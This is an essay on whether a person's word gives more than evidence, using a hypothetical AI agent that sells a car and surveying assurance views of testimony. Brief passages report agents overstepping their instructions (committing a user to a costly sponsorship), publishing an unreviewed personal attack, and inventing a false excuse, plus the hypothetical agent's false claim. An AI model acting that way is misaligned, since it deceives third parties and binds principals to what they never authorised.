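# What Is Lost When an AI Agent Speaks in Place of a Person

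## What does it mean for an AI agent to speak for someone?

An AI agent is a software system that acts and sends messages for someone over several steps, often without that person approving each step. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and people use them to answer buyers, haggle with dealers, write to colleagues and book travel. Their messages contain claims and commitments that other people rely on. Philosophers have long asked what a listener gets from another person's word besides evidence about the world. That question now matters in practice because agents often send words that no person chose.

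In a hypothetical case, Ana has an AI agent handle the sale of her car. Ben writes to ask about it, and the agent replies that the car has never been in an accident and that Ana will hold it for him until Friday. Ana reads neither message. In fact, the car has been in an accident, and on Thursday Ana sells it to someone else.

### The parties

Ana is the principal, the person or organisation the agent speaks or acts for. Ben is the listener. The provider makes the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. If Ana uses a selling app, the app's owner is the deployer. If she sets up an agent on her own computer, she is both deployer and principal, as is an airline that runs a chatbot on its own website.

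The word "agent" can mislead because in law an agent is a person with the power to bind a principal, and calling software an agent does not give it that power. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) write that the human is still the principal and the software exercises delegated authority. They say anyone dealing with such software would want to know which agent is acting, on whose behalf, and exactly what the principal authorised it to do. Ben knows, at most, on whose behalf the agent is acting.

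In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that reach people other than their user. They found that these assistants often still organise memory, permissions and authority around one person, and they note that the standard chat format has a single "user" role for all human input. They call someone who never operates the assistant but is affected by its outputs or actions a "non-user". Ben is a non-user because he can only write back to the agent, while Ana can change its settings.

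### Statements, promises and what they create

The message about the accident is a statement. It was false when Ben received it, and nothing Ana did afterwards could make it true. The message about Friday is a commitment, which Ana could still have kept as late as Thursday if she had known about it.

An assertion is a claim that something is the case. *The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) argues that a speaker who asserts something takes on two burdens. The first is accountability, which means that if the claim turns out false, other people may criticise the speaker or think less of them as a source. The second is a responsibility to respond when someone fairly asks "How do you know?" or "Is that true?" The speaker must then give reasons, refer the questioner to whoever supplied the information, or take the claim back. A guess carries less responsibility, so someone who says "I guess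 Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question of whether it is true, unlike someone who states it flatly. If Ana's agent had written "I have no record of an accident", Ben would have received a weaker claim, and a more honest one if the agent had never seen the car's history.

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, in or out of court. Philosophers disagree about its exact conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some equate testimony with assertion, while C. A. J. Coady also requires that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the matter truly, and address people who need evidence on it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which a speaker reasonably intends an act of communication to convey some information, from hearer testimony, in which a hearer reasonably takes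 the act that way, whatever the speaker intended. With human speakers the two usually coincide. The message Ben received was hearer testimony, because he reasonably took it as information about the car, but it was not speaker testimony from Ana, who did not know of the message and so did not intend to convey anything about accidents.

A promise creates a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, this duty is odd because it is voluntary, an act of will seems to create it immediately, and the promisor owes it only to the person who received the promise. By contrast, everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. The last feature makes the duty to keep a promise a directed duty, which *Directed Duties* (May 2015) defines as a duty an agent owes to some party whom a violation would wrong. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, if Jay-Z breaks his promise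 to Beyoncé to be faithful, he does wrong and also wrongs her in particular.

When someone breaks a duty, it matters whom they owed it to. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that this person is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If Ana promised Ben anything, only he could forgive her for selling the car on Thursday, though a passer-by may think badly of her for it. The example leaves open whether she did promise. The sentence "Ana will hold it for you" has the form of a promise, but it is hard to see where Ana herself chose to make one.

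### Reliable, answerable, liable

Reliability is how often a source's statements of a given kind are true. A fuel gauge, a weather station and an AI agent can all be reliable. To be answerable is to be open to a justified demand to give reasons, correct the record, apologise or make good. A driver might well demand an apology from a mechanic who wrongly called a fuel gauge sound, but not from the gauge itself. The philosopher Mark Jary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, counts social sanctions against misleading claims among the things that separate assertion "from other forms of information transfer". On that account, a source could reliably transfer true information without asserting anything.

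Legal liability, where a court or tribunal can order someone to pay or perform, is a separate matter. A friend who gives wrong directions owes an apology but not damages. A company, however, can be liable for a sentence that nobody there wrote or read. A 2024 ruling, quoted in The Autopian, held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Such a ruling decides who pays, but there may still be nobody who can explain why the sentence was there.

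The two messages to Ben also needed different things to be reliable. Better data about the car would have prevented the false statement, but it would not have kept the car in Ana's drive until Friday. That depended on Ana, who didn't know Ben had been told "Ana will hold it." An agent's commitments can be no more dependable than the connection between the agent and the person who has to carry them out.

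### Four degrees of delegation

All of this depends partly on how much of the writing Ana leaves to the agent. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, contrasts a system that helps a person draft an email with one that receives a colleague's message, works out what the person might want to say and sends the answer by itself. There are at least two other degrees of delegation, and products on sale in 2026 come close to all four.

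At the first degree, the agent passes on the exact words the principal has chosen. Pure cases are rare, since passing on fixed text hardly needs AI. The closest is a Facebook Marketplace feature that Meta (2026) announced in March. When a buyer asks whether an item is available, the software can send an automatic reply based on the listing's description, price and pickup location. The seller can preview and edit the reply while creating the listing. A seller who reads the text and keeps it has chosen those words, even though software drafted them. The reply may still be wrong by the time it is sent, because the item may already be gone.

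At the second degree, the agent drafts a particular message and the principal reads it before it is sent. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, works this way for actions that Meta considers sensitive. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can negotiate for people and help them get more for a car, but it checks with them before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of liability for harm that agents cause, notes that the chain of events is short when a model only drafts: the user types a request, the model produces text, and the user decides whether to send it. If Ana's agent had worked this way, she would have seen the claim about the accident and could have removed it.

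That safeguard works only when the principal reads what they approve. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried people would approve requests by reflex if the agent asked about every small thing. A principal who taps "approve" on forty messages a day has formally sent all of them, even if they read only five.

Partly for that reason, Muse also operates at the third degree, where the agent speaks under standing instructions. The principal decides in advance what the agent may do, and the agent composes and sends individual messages within those limits. According to Axios, lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a fresh request, and the user can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time. CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City*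 (2026) gives a purer example. Chris Hudson, who manages a Subaru dealership, used a buying agent from the company CarEdge on his own sales staff without warning them. Two salespeople spent four hours working the deal without knowing they were dealing with a machine. "It's all parameters with the agent," Hudson said. Parameters like these constrain a price well but factual claims badly, because nobody can list beforehand every question a buyer might ask about a car.

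At the fourth degree the principal supplies a goal, and nobody reviews what the agent says in pursuit of it. Yao recounts two incidents from early 2026. In the first, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the second, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer that its operator had not read.

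The same arrangement can also go smoothly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents for 69 of the company's employees bargained over the employees' belongings and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents made the deals without the employees' approval, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. Even so, one agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply with a made-up excuse about being busy moving into a new place. The excuse was harmless, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from making an equally fluent false claim about a car's accident history. The experimenters do not think agents should run this way outside an experiment.

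The line between the third and fourth degrees is not sharp. The Project Deal agents had asking prices and some instructions on style from a short interview, which is a standing instruction of sorts. An agent that oversteps its instructions, as Heyneman's did, has in effect moved itself to the fourth degree without telling anyone. Ana's case could fall on either side, and Ben would see the same message in both. If she told the agent to describe the car as accident-free, the falsehood is hers and the agent only chose the wording. If she asked only for a good price, the agent supplied the claim, and she learns of it when Ben complains.

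### How widely agents now speak for people

The practice is still small but growing, and the figures are rough. When Muse appeared, the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called it one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company and noted that agents were not yet widely used outside programming. That may change quickly because Meta offers a free version. Marketplace receives more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada, so the automatic replies could reach many sellers, but Meta doesn't say how many use them.

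Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) reported in September that CarEdge's customers had deployed its car-buying agent more than 10,000 times. By May 2026, CDG News put the company's total at over 100,000 negotiations between an agent and a human. One deployment can involve several dealers, so the two counts may not measure the same thing, but use has clearly grown. Hudson's estimate that deals between two agents make up half a percent of car sales deserves less trust, because he also says he could find no such sale before the one at his own dealership, where his agents have completed a few more since.

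Some businesses object to dealing with agents. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Most listeners have no such policy and, like Hudson's salespeople, may not know they need one.

Errors like the one about Ana's car will probably become rarer as agents improve, so the harder question is whether anything is still missing when the agent is usually right. Suppose that Ana's agent is right about accident histories 98 times in 100, and that Ana, who might forget an accident or want to hide it, would be right 95 times. The agent's message is then better evidence about the car than Ana's own word. Some philosophers hold that with her word, Ben would also have had a person who had taken responsibility towards him for its truth.

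## Why might a person's word give more than evidence?

Philosophers call the act of taking such responsibility an assurance. On the assurance view, Ben would have gained something further from Ana's assurance. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* defines the view by two claims. The first is that people do give one another assurances, and that these are an important part of testimony. The second is that an assurance can itself help justify the listener's belief, sometimes well enough to give the listener knowledge. On the rival evidential view, a statement supports belief only as evidence, the way a gauge reading does, so if the agent is right more often than Ana, it is the better source on the car.

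The disagreement belongs to an older debate about when people may believe what they are told. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs independent grounds for thinking a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that favours Reid's view, in which a traveller in a new country asks someone on the street for directions and seems justified in believing the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the person. The case of an anonymous blogger favours Hume's view, since it would be foolish to believe the blogger merely because nothing counts against them.

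In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) thinks both camps misunderstand trust. A listener with good evidence that a speaker is reliable doesn't need to trust her, because he can treat her as a "truth-gauge". Nor does anyone have even a provisional right to take the word of someone utterly untrustworthy. Hinchman looks instead at what happens between two people when one tells the other something.

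### Believing the speaker

A listener can believe a statement without believing the person who made it. A review of Richard Moran's *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man with a strong Scottish accent who says that he is Scottish. If his accent is what convinces you, you believe what he said without believing him.

In other cases the speaker's own opinion hardly matters. *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran, 2005) describes someone who guides another person through a proof, where the steps themselves convince the listener. It also gives the example of a student who outlines the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, though he privately doubts the account. The teacher wants to know whether the student followed the lectures, and the student isn't asking anyone to believe him about the war.

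On one view, a listener who believes a speaker uses her words to find out what she believes, then uses her belief as a guide to the facts. Moran finds a pure form of this view in Plotinus, who imagined souls free of their bodies that know each other's thoughts and don't need speech. If statements matter only as signs of belief, reading minds would be better than listening, because nobody could lie. It would also prevent a sincere speaker from misleading others when she is wrong about what she believes.

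Moran argues that someone who could read minds would still miss something by not being told, and he compares telling with apologising. Someone's face may show remorse more reliably than words could, yet the injured person may still want an apology. By apologising, the other person owns up to the remorse and addresses it to the one they hurt. Similarly, if Ana stands by calmly while Ben inspects the car she is selling, he may rightly conclude that she thinks it sound. But if the car turns out to have been in a crash, she can say that she never told him anything.

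### The argument from evidence and intention

Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* develops the philosopher Angus Ross's idea that telling someone something gives them a reason essentially different in kind from ordinary evidence. The argument starts with how ordinary evidence works. A door panel in slightly the wrong shade suggests that a car has been hit, whether or not its owner has noticed it and whatever she wants a buyer to think. Moran makes the general point that when something a person does is evidence for a fact, its force doesn't depend on whether that person knows it is evidence.

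Evidence can lose its value when someone has arranged it. In a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, Moran mentions a footprint and a cigarette butt in an ashtray. An investigator who learns that someone planted the butt to lead him to a particular conclusion will stop relying on it. But a statement is always arranged in this sense. If Ana herself writes "It has never been in an accident", she writes it so that Ben will believe it, and Ben knows that. If her sentence were the same kind of evidence as the cigarette butt, her purpose should count against it. Usually it doesn't, and Ben would have less to rely on if he learned that she had typed the words by accident.

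Moran concludes that Ana's sentence gives Ben a reason because she freely offers it as one and takes responsibility for it. In his book, he writes that the speaker presents herself as "a kind of guarantor" (quoted in Lawlor, *Telling as Joint Action*, 2019). If electrical stimulation of Ana's brain had produced the same words, Ben might still have learned something from them, but Ana would not have guaranteed them.

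The step about arranged evidence is the weakest. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people can also produce evidence for someone's benefit, and that knowing this needn't discredit it. A walker who sees stones piled to mark a path doesn't trust them less because somebody put them there. So the argument doesn't prove that statements are not evidence, but it does show a difference between a statement and a door panel. A listener who relies on a statement in the ordinary way relies on the speaker's choice to make it.

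Even philosophers sympathetic to this view have not settled how much conscious control that choice requires. Moran counts words as an assurance even when the speaker blurts them out and at once regrets them. Lawlor tests this with the example of Sabine, who loses patience during a game of tennis and blurts out that her friend is very competitive. Sabine is still responsible for what she said. Yet she seems to learn what she has said only when she hears it or sees her friend's face, whereas Moran holds that speakers know what they are doing in speaking without having to observe themselves.

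Like Marsili, Moran expects a speaker to justify her claim when challenged, but he also expects her to clarify and interpret it. Ben could ask Ana what she counts as an accident and whether the odd-coloured panel changes her mind. If he had only inferred her opinion from her manner, he would have to work this out himself. As the reviewer reconstructs Moran's account, Ana also gives Ben a right to complain if she cannot meet these responsibilities.

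Moran doesn't claim that every assurance is a good reason to believe. In the critical study *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt reads him as proposing two stages. First, Ana's assurance makes her sentence a reason for Ben to believe that the car is undamaged. Second, whether that reason is a good one depends on things she can't settle by speaking, such as whether she is sincere and took proper care over the facts. A seller who never looked into the car's past still gives her buyer a reason, but a poor one.

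### What it takes to tell someone something

Hinchman distinguishes telling a person something from merely asserting it in that person's presence. A speaker tells a listener something when she asserts it, intending to give him a provisional right to believe it, and he recognises that intention. She intends his recognition alone to give him that right. She is, in Hinchman's phrase, inviting him to trust her rather than asking him to assemble evidence about her.

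Suppose Ana writes to Ben herself about the accident. If he takes her message for a joke, she has tried to tell him and failed. If he understands it but doesn't trust her, she has told him, but he has declined the invitation and doesn't gain the right she offered. If he trusts her, he gains that right, but strong contrary evidence can still defeat it. He may not believe her claim if, for example, a mechanic has already shown him a repaired chassis.

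Ben's trust must also be reasonable. According to Hinchman, it is unreasonable if Ana is in fact untrustworthy about the car, or if there is good evidence that she is untrustworthy and Ben ought to have it. He doesn't need positive evidence that she is trustworthy. Hinchman compares this with memory. A man who remembers eating cereal this morning may believe that he did without first checking how reliable his memory has been, as long as it is in fact reliable about such things. So for Hinchman, Ben's trust is reasonable only if Ana is trustworthy, but Ben needn't use her trustworthiness as a premise in his reasoning.

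Hinchman supports the distinction between telling and asserting by looking at when a listener slights a speaker. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he treats this as no reason at all to think so, he slights her. He doesn't slight her if he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Nor does he necessarily slight her if he ignores what he heard her tell someone else. Likewise, Ben could say without offence that an earlier owner may have hidden a crash from Ana, but he would slight her by saying that her word counts for nothing. Buyers of used cars often come close to saying that, and many sellers take little offence, so the invitation to trust may be weaker in trade than between friends.

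Speakers also know how to avoid this responsibility. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to see that she was cruel to her mother, but he expects an argument if he tells her. So he muses aloud, as though to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may take the hint, but she can't demand that he justify an accusation he never addressed to her. A seller can do this more openly by saying, "It's never been hit, but don't take my word for it. Here's the registration number, so look it up." She still asserts that the car is undamaged, and could look foolish if it isn't, but she has withdrawn the offer to let Ben rely on her word.

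The listener also has a part in this, and Lawlor thinks Moran's later work makes that part larger. She suggests treating telling as a joint action, in which the speaker proposes to give the listener a reason and the listener accepts. A street preacher who announces to a passer-by that he is saved gives no such reason if the passer-by lowers his gaze and hurries on. A dying woman who confesses a crime to a figure she can barely see does give one, even though she never learns whether her listener understood. Lawlor infers that the listener needn't signal acceptance, and that what matters may be whether a reasonable listener could accept in those circumstances.

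### A reason from one person to another

Benjamin McMyler makes more of the relation between speaker and listener than Moran does. As Nickel explains, McMyler borrows from Stephen Darwall the idea of a second-personal reason, which has force only because one person gives it to another, who recognises the giver's authority to do so. Evidence is available to anyone who observes it, but McMyler thinks an assurance is available only to the people the speaker addresses, just as only the person who received a promise can demand that the speaker keep it. Darwall thought there were second-personal reasons for action but not for belief. Moran (2013), in *Testimony, Illocution and the Second Person*, opposes this restriction, but he thinks an eavesdropper has the same reason to believe as the person addressed, and that only the person addressed has the right to complain.

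According to the summary of a talk by Elizabeth Fricker on the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) page, McMyler thinks philosophers resist the idea that a person's word gives more than evidence because the evidential view rests on an ideal of "epistemic autonomy", in which each person answers for their own beliefs. His main argument against that ideal is that people regularly hand part of this responsibility to someone else.

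In Nickel's example, someone wonders whether a library has Shakespeare's diaries, and his friend Frost tells him it doesn't. Macy later challenges him to show that the diaries aren't there. Instead of searching the catalogue or the shelves, he can say that Frost told him. Philosophers call this buck-passing, because it passes the demand for justification to Frost. If Frost can't justify the claim, he can be criticized for insincerity or for speaking without enough evidence. If Frost heard it from a librarian, he may pass the demand on to the librarian.

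McMyler argues that if Frost's statement were only evidence, the listener would have had to gather and weigh it himself, and it would be his job to defend the result. But he may refer Macy to Frost instead. This makes sense if Frost took on that responsibility in making the statement, but the evidential view cannot explain it. Had the listener relied on the catalogue, he could have shown Macy the entry, but he would have had to defend his reliance on it himself. *The epistemic significance of address* (McMyler, 2013) holds that the right to refer challenges back to the speaker distinguishes her addressees from everyone else who hears her.

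If Ben's sister asks how he knows that his new car was never in a crash, he can naturally answer that the seller, Ana, told him. That gives them both someone to go back to. It is less clear what this familiar practice shows about justification, since Ben may be entitled to send his sister to Ana even if he had little reason to believe Ana in the first place.

Nickel suggests a way to close the gap. Ana knows that Ben may later ask her to justify what she says, so she has a motive to say only what she can support. That makes her statements more reliable, and Ben can work this out by considering her position. The suggestion is plausible, but a defender of the evidential view could accept the reason it gives Ben, because responsibility matters here by making speakers careful. McMyler needs the stronger claim that Ana's taking responsibility gives Ben a different kind of reason.

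McMyler's account also has an awkward result for lies. A review of his *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that, on his account, an insincere speaker hasn't taken on the responsibility that would let her listener refer challenges to her. The reviewer questions whether this is plausible, given how often people lie. If Ana lied to Ben, he would seem to have a stronger claim to an explanation from her than if she had been sincere.

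### General norms or something like a promise

Nickel distinguishes two versions of the view, which differ on where the listener's right to believe comes from. In the norms-of-assertion version, it comes from rules that govern every assertion, for instance that people should assert only what they know or have enough reason to believe. The rule applies to Ana as soon as she makes a claim, and Ben may count on her to follow it, much as drivers count on others to stop at red lights. Robert Brandom's account of assertion is similar, since it holds that anyone who makes a claim commits to justifying it.

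In the real-commitment version, the right comes from a commitment that a speaker makes to particular listeners, as in a promise. An assurance is then a special kind of assertion. One reason for thinking so is that a student who writes down a date in an exam asserts it, but doesn't expect the examiner to settle an open question by relying on him. Most of the argument in the field concerns this version, which includes McMyler's account. In an essay on assertion and testimony, Hinchman connects the two by proposing the rule that a speaker should assert only what he would be in a position to tell someone.

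The comparison with promising is only partly sound. Schmitt grants that people often give assurances, but he lists several ways in which assurances differ from promises. If Ana says she will hold the car for Ben and he only shrugs, she has not made a promise, and he cannot rebuke her for selling it. But when she tells him that the car has never been in an accident, she is committed whether he accepts or not. An assurance gives less reason to believe when it is lukewarm, but a lukewarm promise is as binding as an emphatic one. A careless promise also still gives the other person a good reason to rely on it, but a careless assurance doesn't. These differences remove some of the support that the real-commitment version draws from promising, but telling could still involve another kind of commitment. Tanesini, in *The gift of testimony*, agrees that telling is a commitment but likens it to offering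 a gift, and draws on the gratitude people feel when they are told something.

The choice between the versions affects how widely the view applies. If Ana posts a listing that anyone can read, the norms-of-assertion version gives every reader some right to rely on it. The real-commitment version requires her to have made a commitment to those readers. It may also cover less of ordinary talk than its defenders suppose. A review of Moran's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it an empirical question how often people give assurances in Moran's sense, and observes that young children tell adults where their toys are but rarely, if ever, do anything so elaborate.

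### What the speaker guarantees

Nickel sets out an earlier account by Lawlor that makes more precise what it means to take responsibility for the truth of a claim. On this account, a speaker who gives an assurance conveys that she knows the claim is true and guarantees it against reasonable alternatives. These are, roughly, situations in which the claim would be false, which the evidence doesn't obviously rule out, and which reasonable people in that setting would have in mind. The guarantee should be good enough for anyone, and it is meant to settle the question, at least for now. By contrast, a committee chair who declares that a stimulus package will reduce unemployment expects disagreement and gives no such guarantee.

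For a used car, one reasonable alternative is that an earlier owner crashed and repaired it. Ana can exclude that if she bought the car new and nobody else has driven it. If she bought it second-hand and never checked its history, she can guarantee only that it has had no accident while she has owned it. She doesn't have to exclude the possibility that somebody swapped it overnight for an identical damaged one.

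Lawlor takes no position on whether such a guarantee justifies belief by itself, and Nickel sees a difficulty there. In one of Lawlor's examples, Henrik finds leftovers in the refrigerator and Serena assures him they are still edible. Her guarantee doesn't improve his position if she is lying or careless, so he also needs grounds for trusting her. But once he has those grounds, the guarantee may seem to add nothing.

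Nickel, drawing on Hinchman, answers that a speaker takes responsibility for fitting what she says to her listener's needs. Nickel imagines a brain-wave detector that accurately shows Henrik that Serena believes the leftovers are edible. Henrik may trust her completely and still not know whether he should eat them, because his standard may differ from hers. If he has just had food poisoning, for example, he may need to be more careful than she would be for herself. When Serena tells him that the food is fine, she presents herself, in Hinchman's words, "as helping him to know in the context of his epistemic needs". She may even be right to assure him of something she doesn't believe herself, if she knows that it meets his standards.

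The same thing can happen with the word "accident". Ana may think it means a collision with another car, and so honestly believe that her car has never been in one, even though she once reversed it into a bollard. If Ben has told her that he plans to tow a caravan and is worried about any damage to the rear, she ought to mention the bollard. A defender of the evidential view can say that a statement fitted to Ben's worries is just better evidence for his purposes. On Hinchman's account, Ana also took responsibility for fitting her statement to those worries, so Ben can complain to her if she answered only by her own standard, even though she believed every word.

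This also helps explain why people sometimes reasonably trust strangers. Hinchman's *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* argues that the listener relies on the speaker's attitude towards him as well as her attitude towards the facts. Even if she has no track record, he may be able to tell how conscientious she is being and how well she responds to his needs. Ana may never have sold a car before, but if she asks Ben what he needs it for and then brings up the bollard herself, he has some grounds for trusting her. An AI agent could ask the same question and tailor its answer just as closely to Ben's needs, but on Hinchman's account Ben would also need someone who had taken responsibility for making the answer fit those needs.

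## Does a guarantee support belief, or does only reliability count?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests the assurance view with a story about an eavesdropper. In the version that Schmitt quotes, a man who thinks he is alone in the office with his colleague Kate tells her that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Earl, who is secretly listening, hears it too. The claim is true and the man has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl know the same amount about how reliable he is, and neither has any reason to doubt him, but he gave his assurance only to Kate. If an assurance helps justify belief, Kate should have more support for her belief than Earl has for his, and Lackey thinks she plainly does not.

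Hinchman and Angus Ross could point to differences between Kate and Earl. Kate may resent the man if he turns out to have been careless, and he may feel slighted if she doubts him. Lackey answers that Earl could resent him as well. Schmitt thinks Hinchman and Ross can meet this objection. Earl may resent that the man broke a general rule against asserting what one isn't in a position to assert, but Kate may also resent that he went back on an offer he made to her. Schmitt then asks what Kate's further complaint has to do with the boss. It gives her no better reason than Earl has to think the affair is real.

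Moran instead grants that Earl gains a reason to believe, but says Earl gains it only because the man was telling Kate something. Someone who overhears "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain" can't ask whether the speaker is reliable about Spanish weather until they know whether he is making a claim about it. Schmitt agrees that Earl has to know what the man was doing with his words, but points out that he would have to know this even if the words were only evidence. In Schmitt's own example, you overhear someone answer a question, believe the answer, and later learn that the speaker was sitting an exam and so wasn't assuring anyone of its truth. You wouldn't conclude that you had never had a reason to believe the answer. You might become less confident if the speaker was a beginner and the question was hard, but that would be because you doubted the speaker's reliability.

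Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, finds a better answer in Moran's later work and explains it with speed limits. Only the police may enforce them, yet every driver can expect most other drivers to keep roughly to the limit, because everyone knows the police are there. Similarly, Kate's right to complain gives the man a motive to have good grounds for what he tells her, and Earl can rely on that motive even though he has no such right. This explains why Earl is as well off as Kate while still giving the assurance a role. But that role is to make the man's words a better sign of the truth, which a defender of the evidential view can accept. McMyler and Hinchman can't use this answer as it stands, because they hold that only the person addressed gets the special kind of reason.

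### Who may complain

Philosophers also disagree about whether an eavesdropper may blame a speaker whose assurance proves false. Lawlor holds that anyone who hears the assurance may do so, whereas McMyler reserves that right for the person addressed. Turri (2014), in *Assertion and Assurance*, put the question to 83 people online. Each read one of two versions of a story in which Sally tells Jeff in private, "NanoGenes is the best investment, I assure you," while Penelope eavesdrops from the next room. In one version Jeff invests because of what Sally said and loses all the money, and in the other Penelope does. Participants rated whether the investor can blame Sally for being wrong, on a six-point scale from "definitely cannot" (−3) to "definitely can" (+3).

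Of those who read about Jeff, whom Sally had assured, 60% said that he could blame her. Only 15% said so of Penelope, the eavesdropper. The average ratings were 0.05 for Jeff and −1.73 for Penelope, so most people thought that Penelope could not blame Sally, but they were divided even about Jeff. An investment tip is partly a forecast, and people may be more willing to blame someone who is wrong about a car's history.

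The result counts against Lawlor's claim about ordinary usage. It gives McMyler only limited support, because Turri asked about blame, not whether Penelope could pass the buck to Sally or had less reason than Jeff to believe the tip. Nickel also suggests that people may be responding to privacy. Demanding that someone justify a remark she made to somebody else intrudes on their conversation, regardless of how good a reason for belief the remark provided. Penelope was spying, so the story can't separate the two explanations. A version in which she overheard Sally by accident on a train might separate them.

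Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, give an example of buck-passing that should worry McMyler. Betsy tells Irene that a certain road is a shortcut to Sydney. Irene passes this on to Dean, who is driving, and they get lost. If Irene defends herself by saying "But Betsy told me", Dean can fairly reply that she shouldn't believe everything she hears. Her defence is much stronger if she can add that Betsy has always given her good directions. Betsy's record seems to excuse Irene, while the bare fact that Betsy told her does little. If McMyler is right, that fact should have moved at least some of the responsibility to Betsy.

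Another of Turri's experiments casts doubt on whether assurance is a separate act. Eighty people read that Jeff told Sally, "We will arrive by five o'clock", and for half of them he added "I assure you". When asked whether Jeff had "told" or "assured" her, 93% of those who saw the extra words chose "assured", as did 50% of those who saw only the plain sentence. The extra words made no detectable difference to whether people thought Sally should allow for Jeff changing his mind. Turri proposes that assuring is just a way of asserting that suits a worried listener. The samples were small and the stories very short, but if he is right, Ana assures Ben whenever she gives an unhedged answer to a question that worries him.

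### Why should responsibility make a claim more likely to be true?

Schmitt's main objection is that an assurance gives the wrong sort of reason. Suppose Ben accepts Ana's invitation to trust her about the car. Accepting gives him some reason to trust her, just as accepting a dinner invitation gives him some reason to go. But a threat can outweigh a reason of that sort. If somebody credibly threatens to hurt Ben for trusting Ana, he has a strong reason not to trust her, even though the threat has no bearing on whether the car has been in an accident. Threats can't outweigh reasons for thinking a claim true, so the reason Ben gained by accepting is a practical one.

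Schmitt sees more hope in the idea that Ana offers to take responsibility for her claim, but he argues that she can only offer to take the consequences if it later turns out that she was careless. She can't offer to have checked the car's history in return for Ben's trust, because by the time she finishes her sentence she either has checked it or hasn't. Schmitt compares her to someone who offers to flip a coin, asks to be believed whichever way it lands, and promises to take the consequences if the result is wrong. That promise may reduce the listener's loss from a mistake, but the coin is still right only half the time. Ben would have something like insurance, which is useful but gives him no information about the car.

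Moran can use his two stages to reply that the coin-flipper gives a reason, but a worthless one. This reply is consistent, but the conditions that separate a good reason from a bad one, such as sincerity and care, are all ones that a reliability theorist would also list. Maitra and Nolan share Nickel's worry that once the listener has grounds for relying on the speaker, the speaker can just say what is so, and a guarantee adds nothing. Moran could answer that "just saying" it already gives an assurance, and half of the people who read Turri's plain sentence might agree.

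A guarantee can also be wrong even when it is sincere and careful. Ana may have studied the car's records, found them clean and given Ben her word, without knowing that an earlier owner had paid cash for a repair and not reported it. Nickel discusses Joseph Shieber's demand that an account of testimony maximise the likelihood that people believe what they hear only if it is true. Nickel replies that, taken literally, the best way to meet this demand is never to believe anyone. Even a fuel gauge can stick, so it is fairer to ask that believing people in the recommended way reliably lead to true beliefs. Nickel thinks the assurance view still has trouble meeting this weaker demand. His example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist exposed in 2011 for basing much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him. He had the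 training, the publications and a reputation to defend, so their trust seems justified on the assurance view. Nickel would rather say that science requires independent checks, which make assurance much less important.

Small children are a further difficulty for the assurance view. Hinchman requires listeners to recognise an invitation to trust, which means they must understand how the speaker intends to affect their thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children can't do this until they are about five or six, yet three-year-olds learn a great deal from their parents. Something other than assurance must justify what they learn. The assurance view can still hold if it is limited to some testimony, such as dealings between adults over a car, but then it can't fully explain how people learn from one another.

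### What trust might add

Paul Faulkner defends the assurance view but thinks it is incomplete without trust. In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) argues that a liar presents herself as answerable for the truth just as an honest speaker does, so a listener needs some reason to believe what a speaker says. If that reason is either evidence of the speaker's honesty, as Hume's followers recommend, or a general right to assume honesty, as Reid's followers recommend, then the assurance view contributes nothing of its own.

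Faulkner answers that trust isn't a belief about the speaker. When Ben trusts Ana to tell him the truth, he expects her to do so partly because he is relying on her, and he thinks well enough of her to presume that she will. He doesn't infer this from her record, and the presumption can survive some evidence against her. If the presumption is true and Ana knows the car's history, Ben's trust connects him to what she knows and gives him what Faulkner calls a justifying reason. If she is lying or doesn't know, he has only a rationalizing reason, which makes his belief reasonable from his perspective but not justified. Ben may be unable to tell which kind of reason he has.

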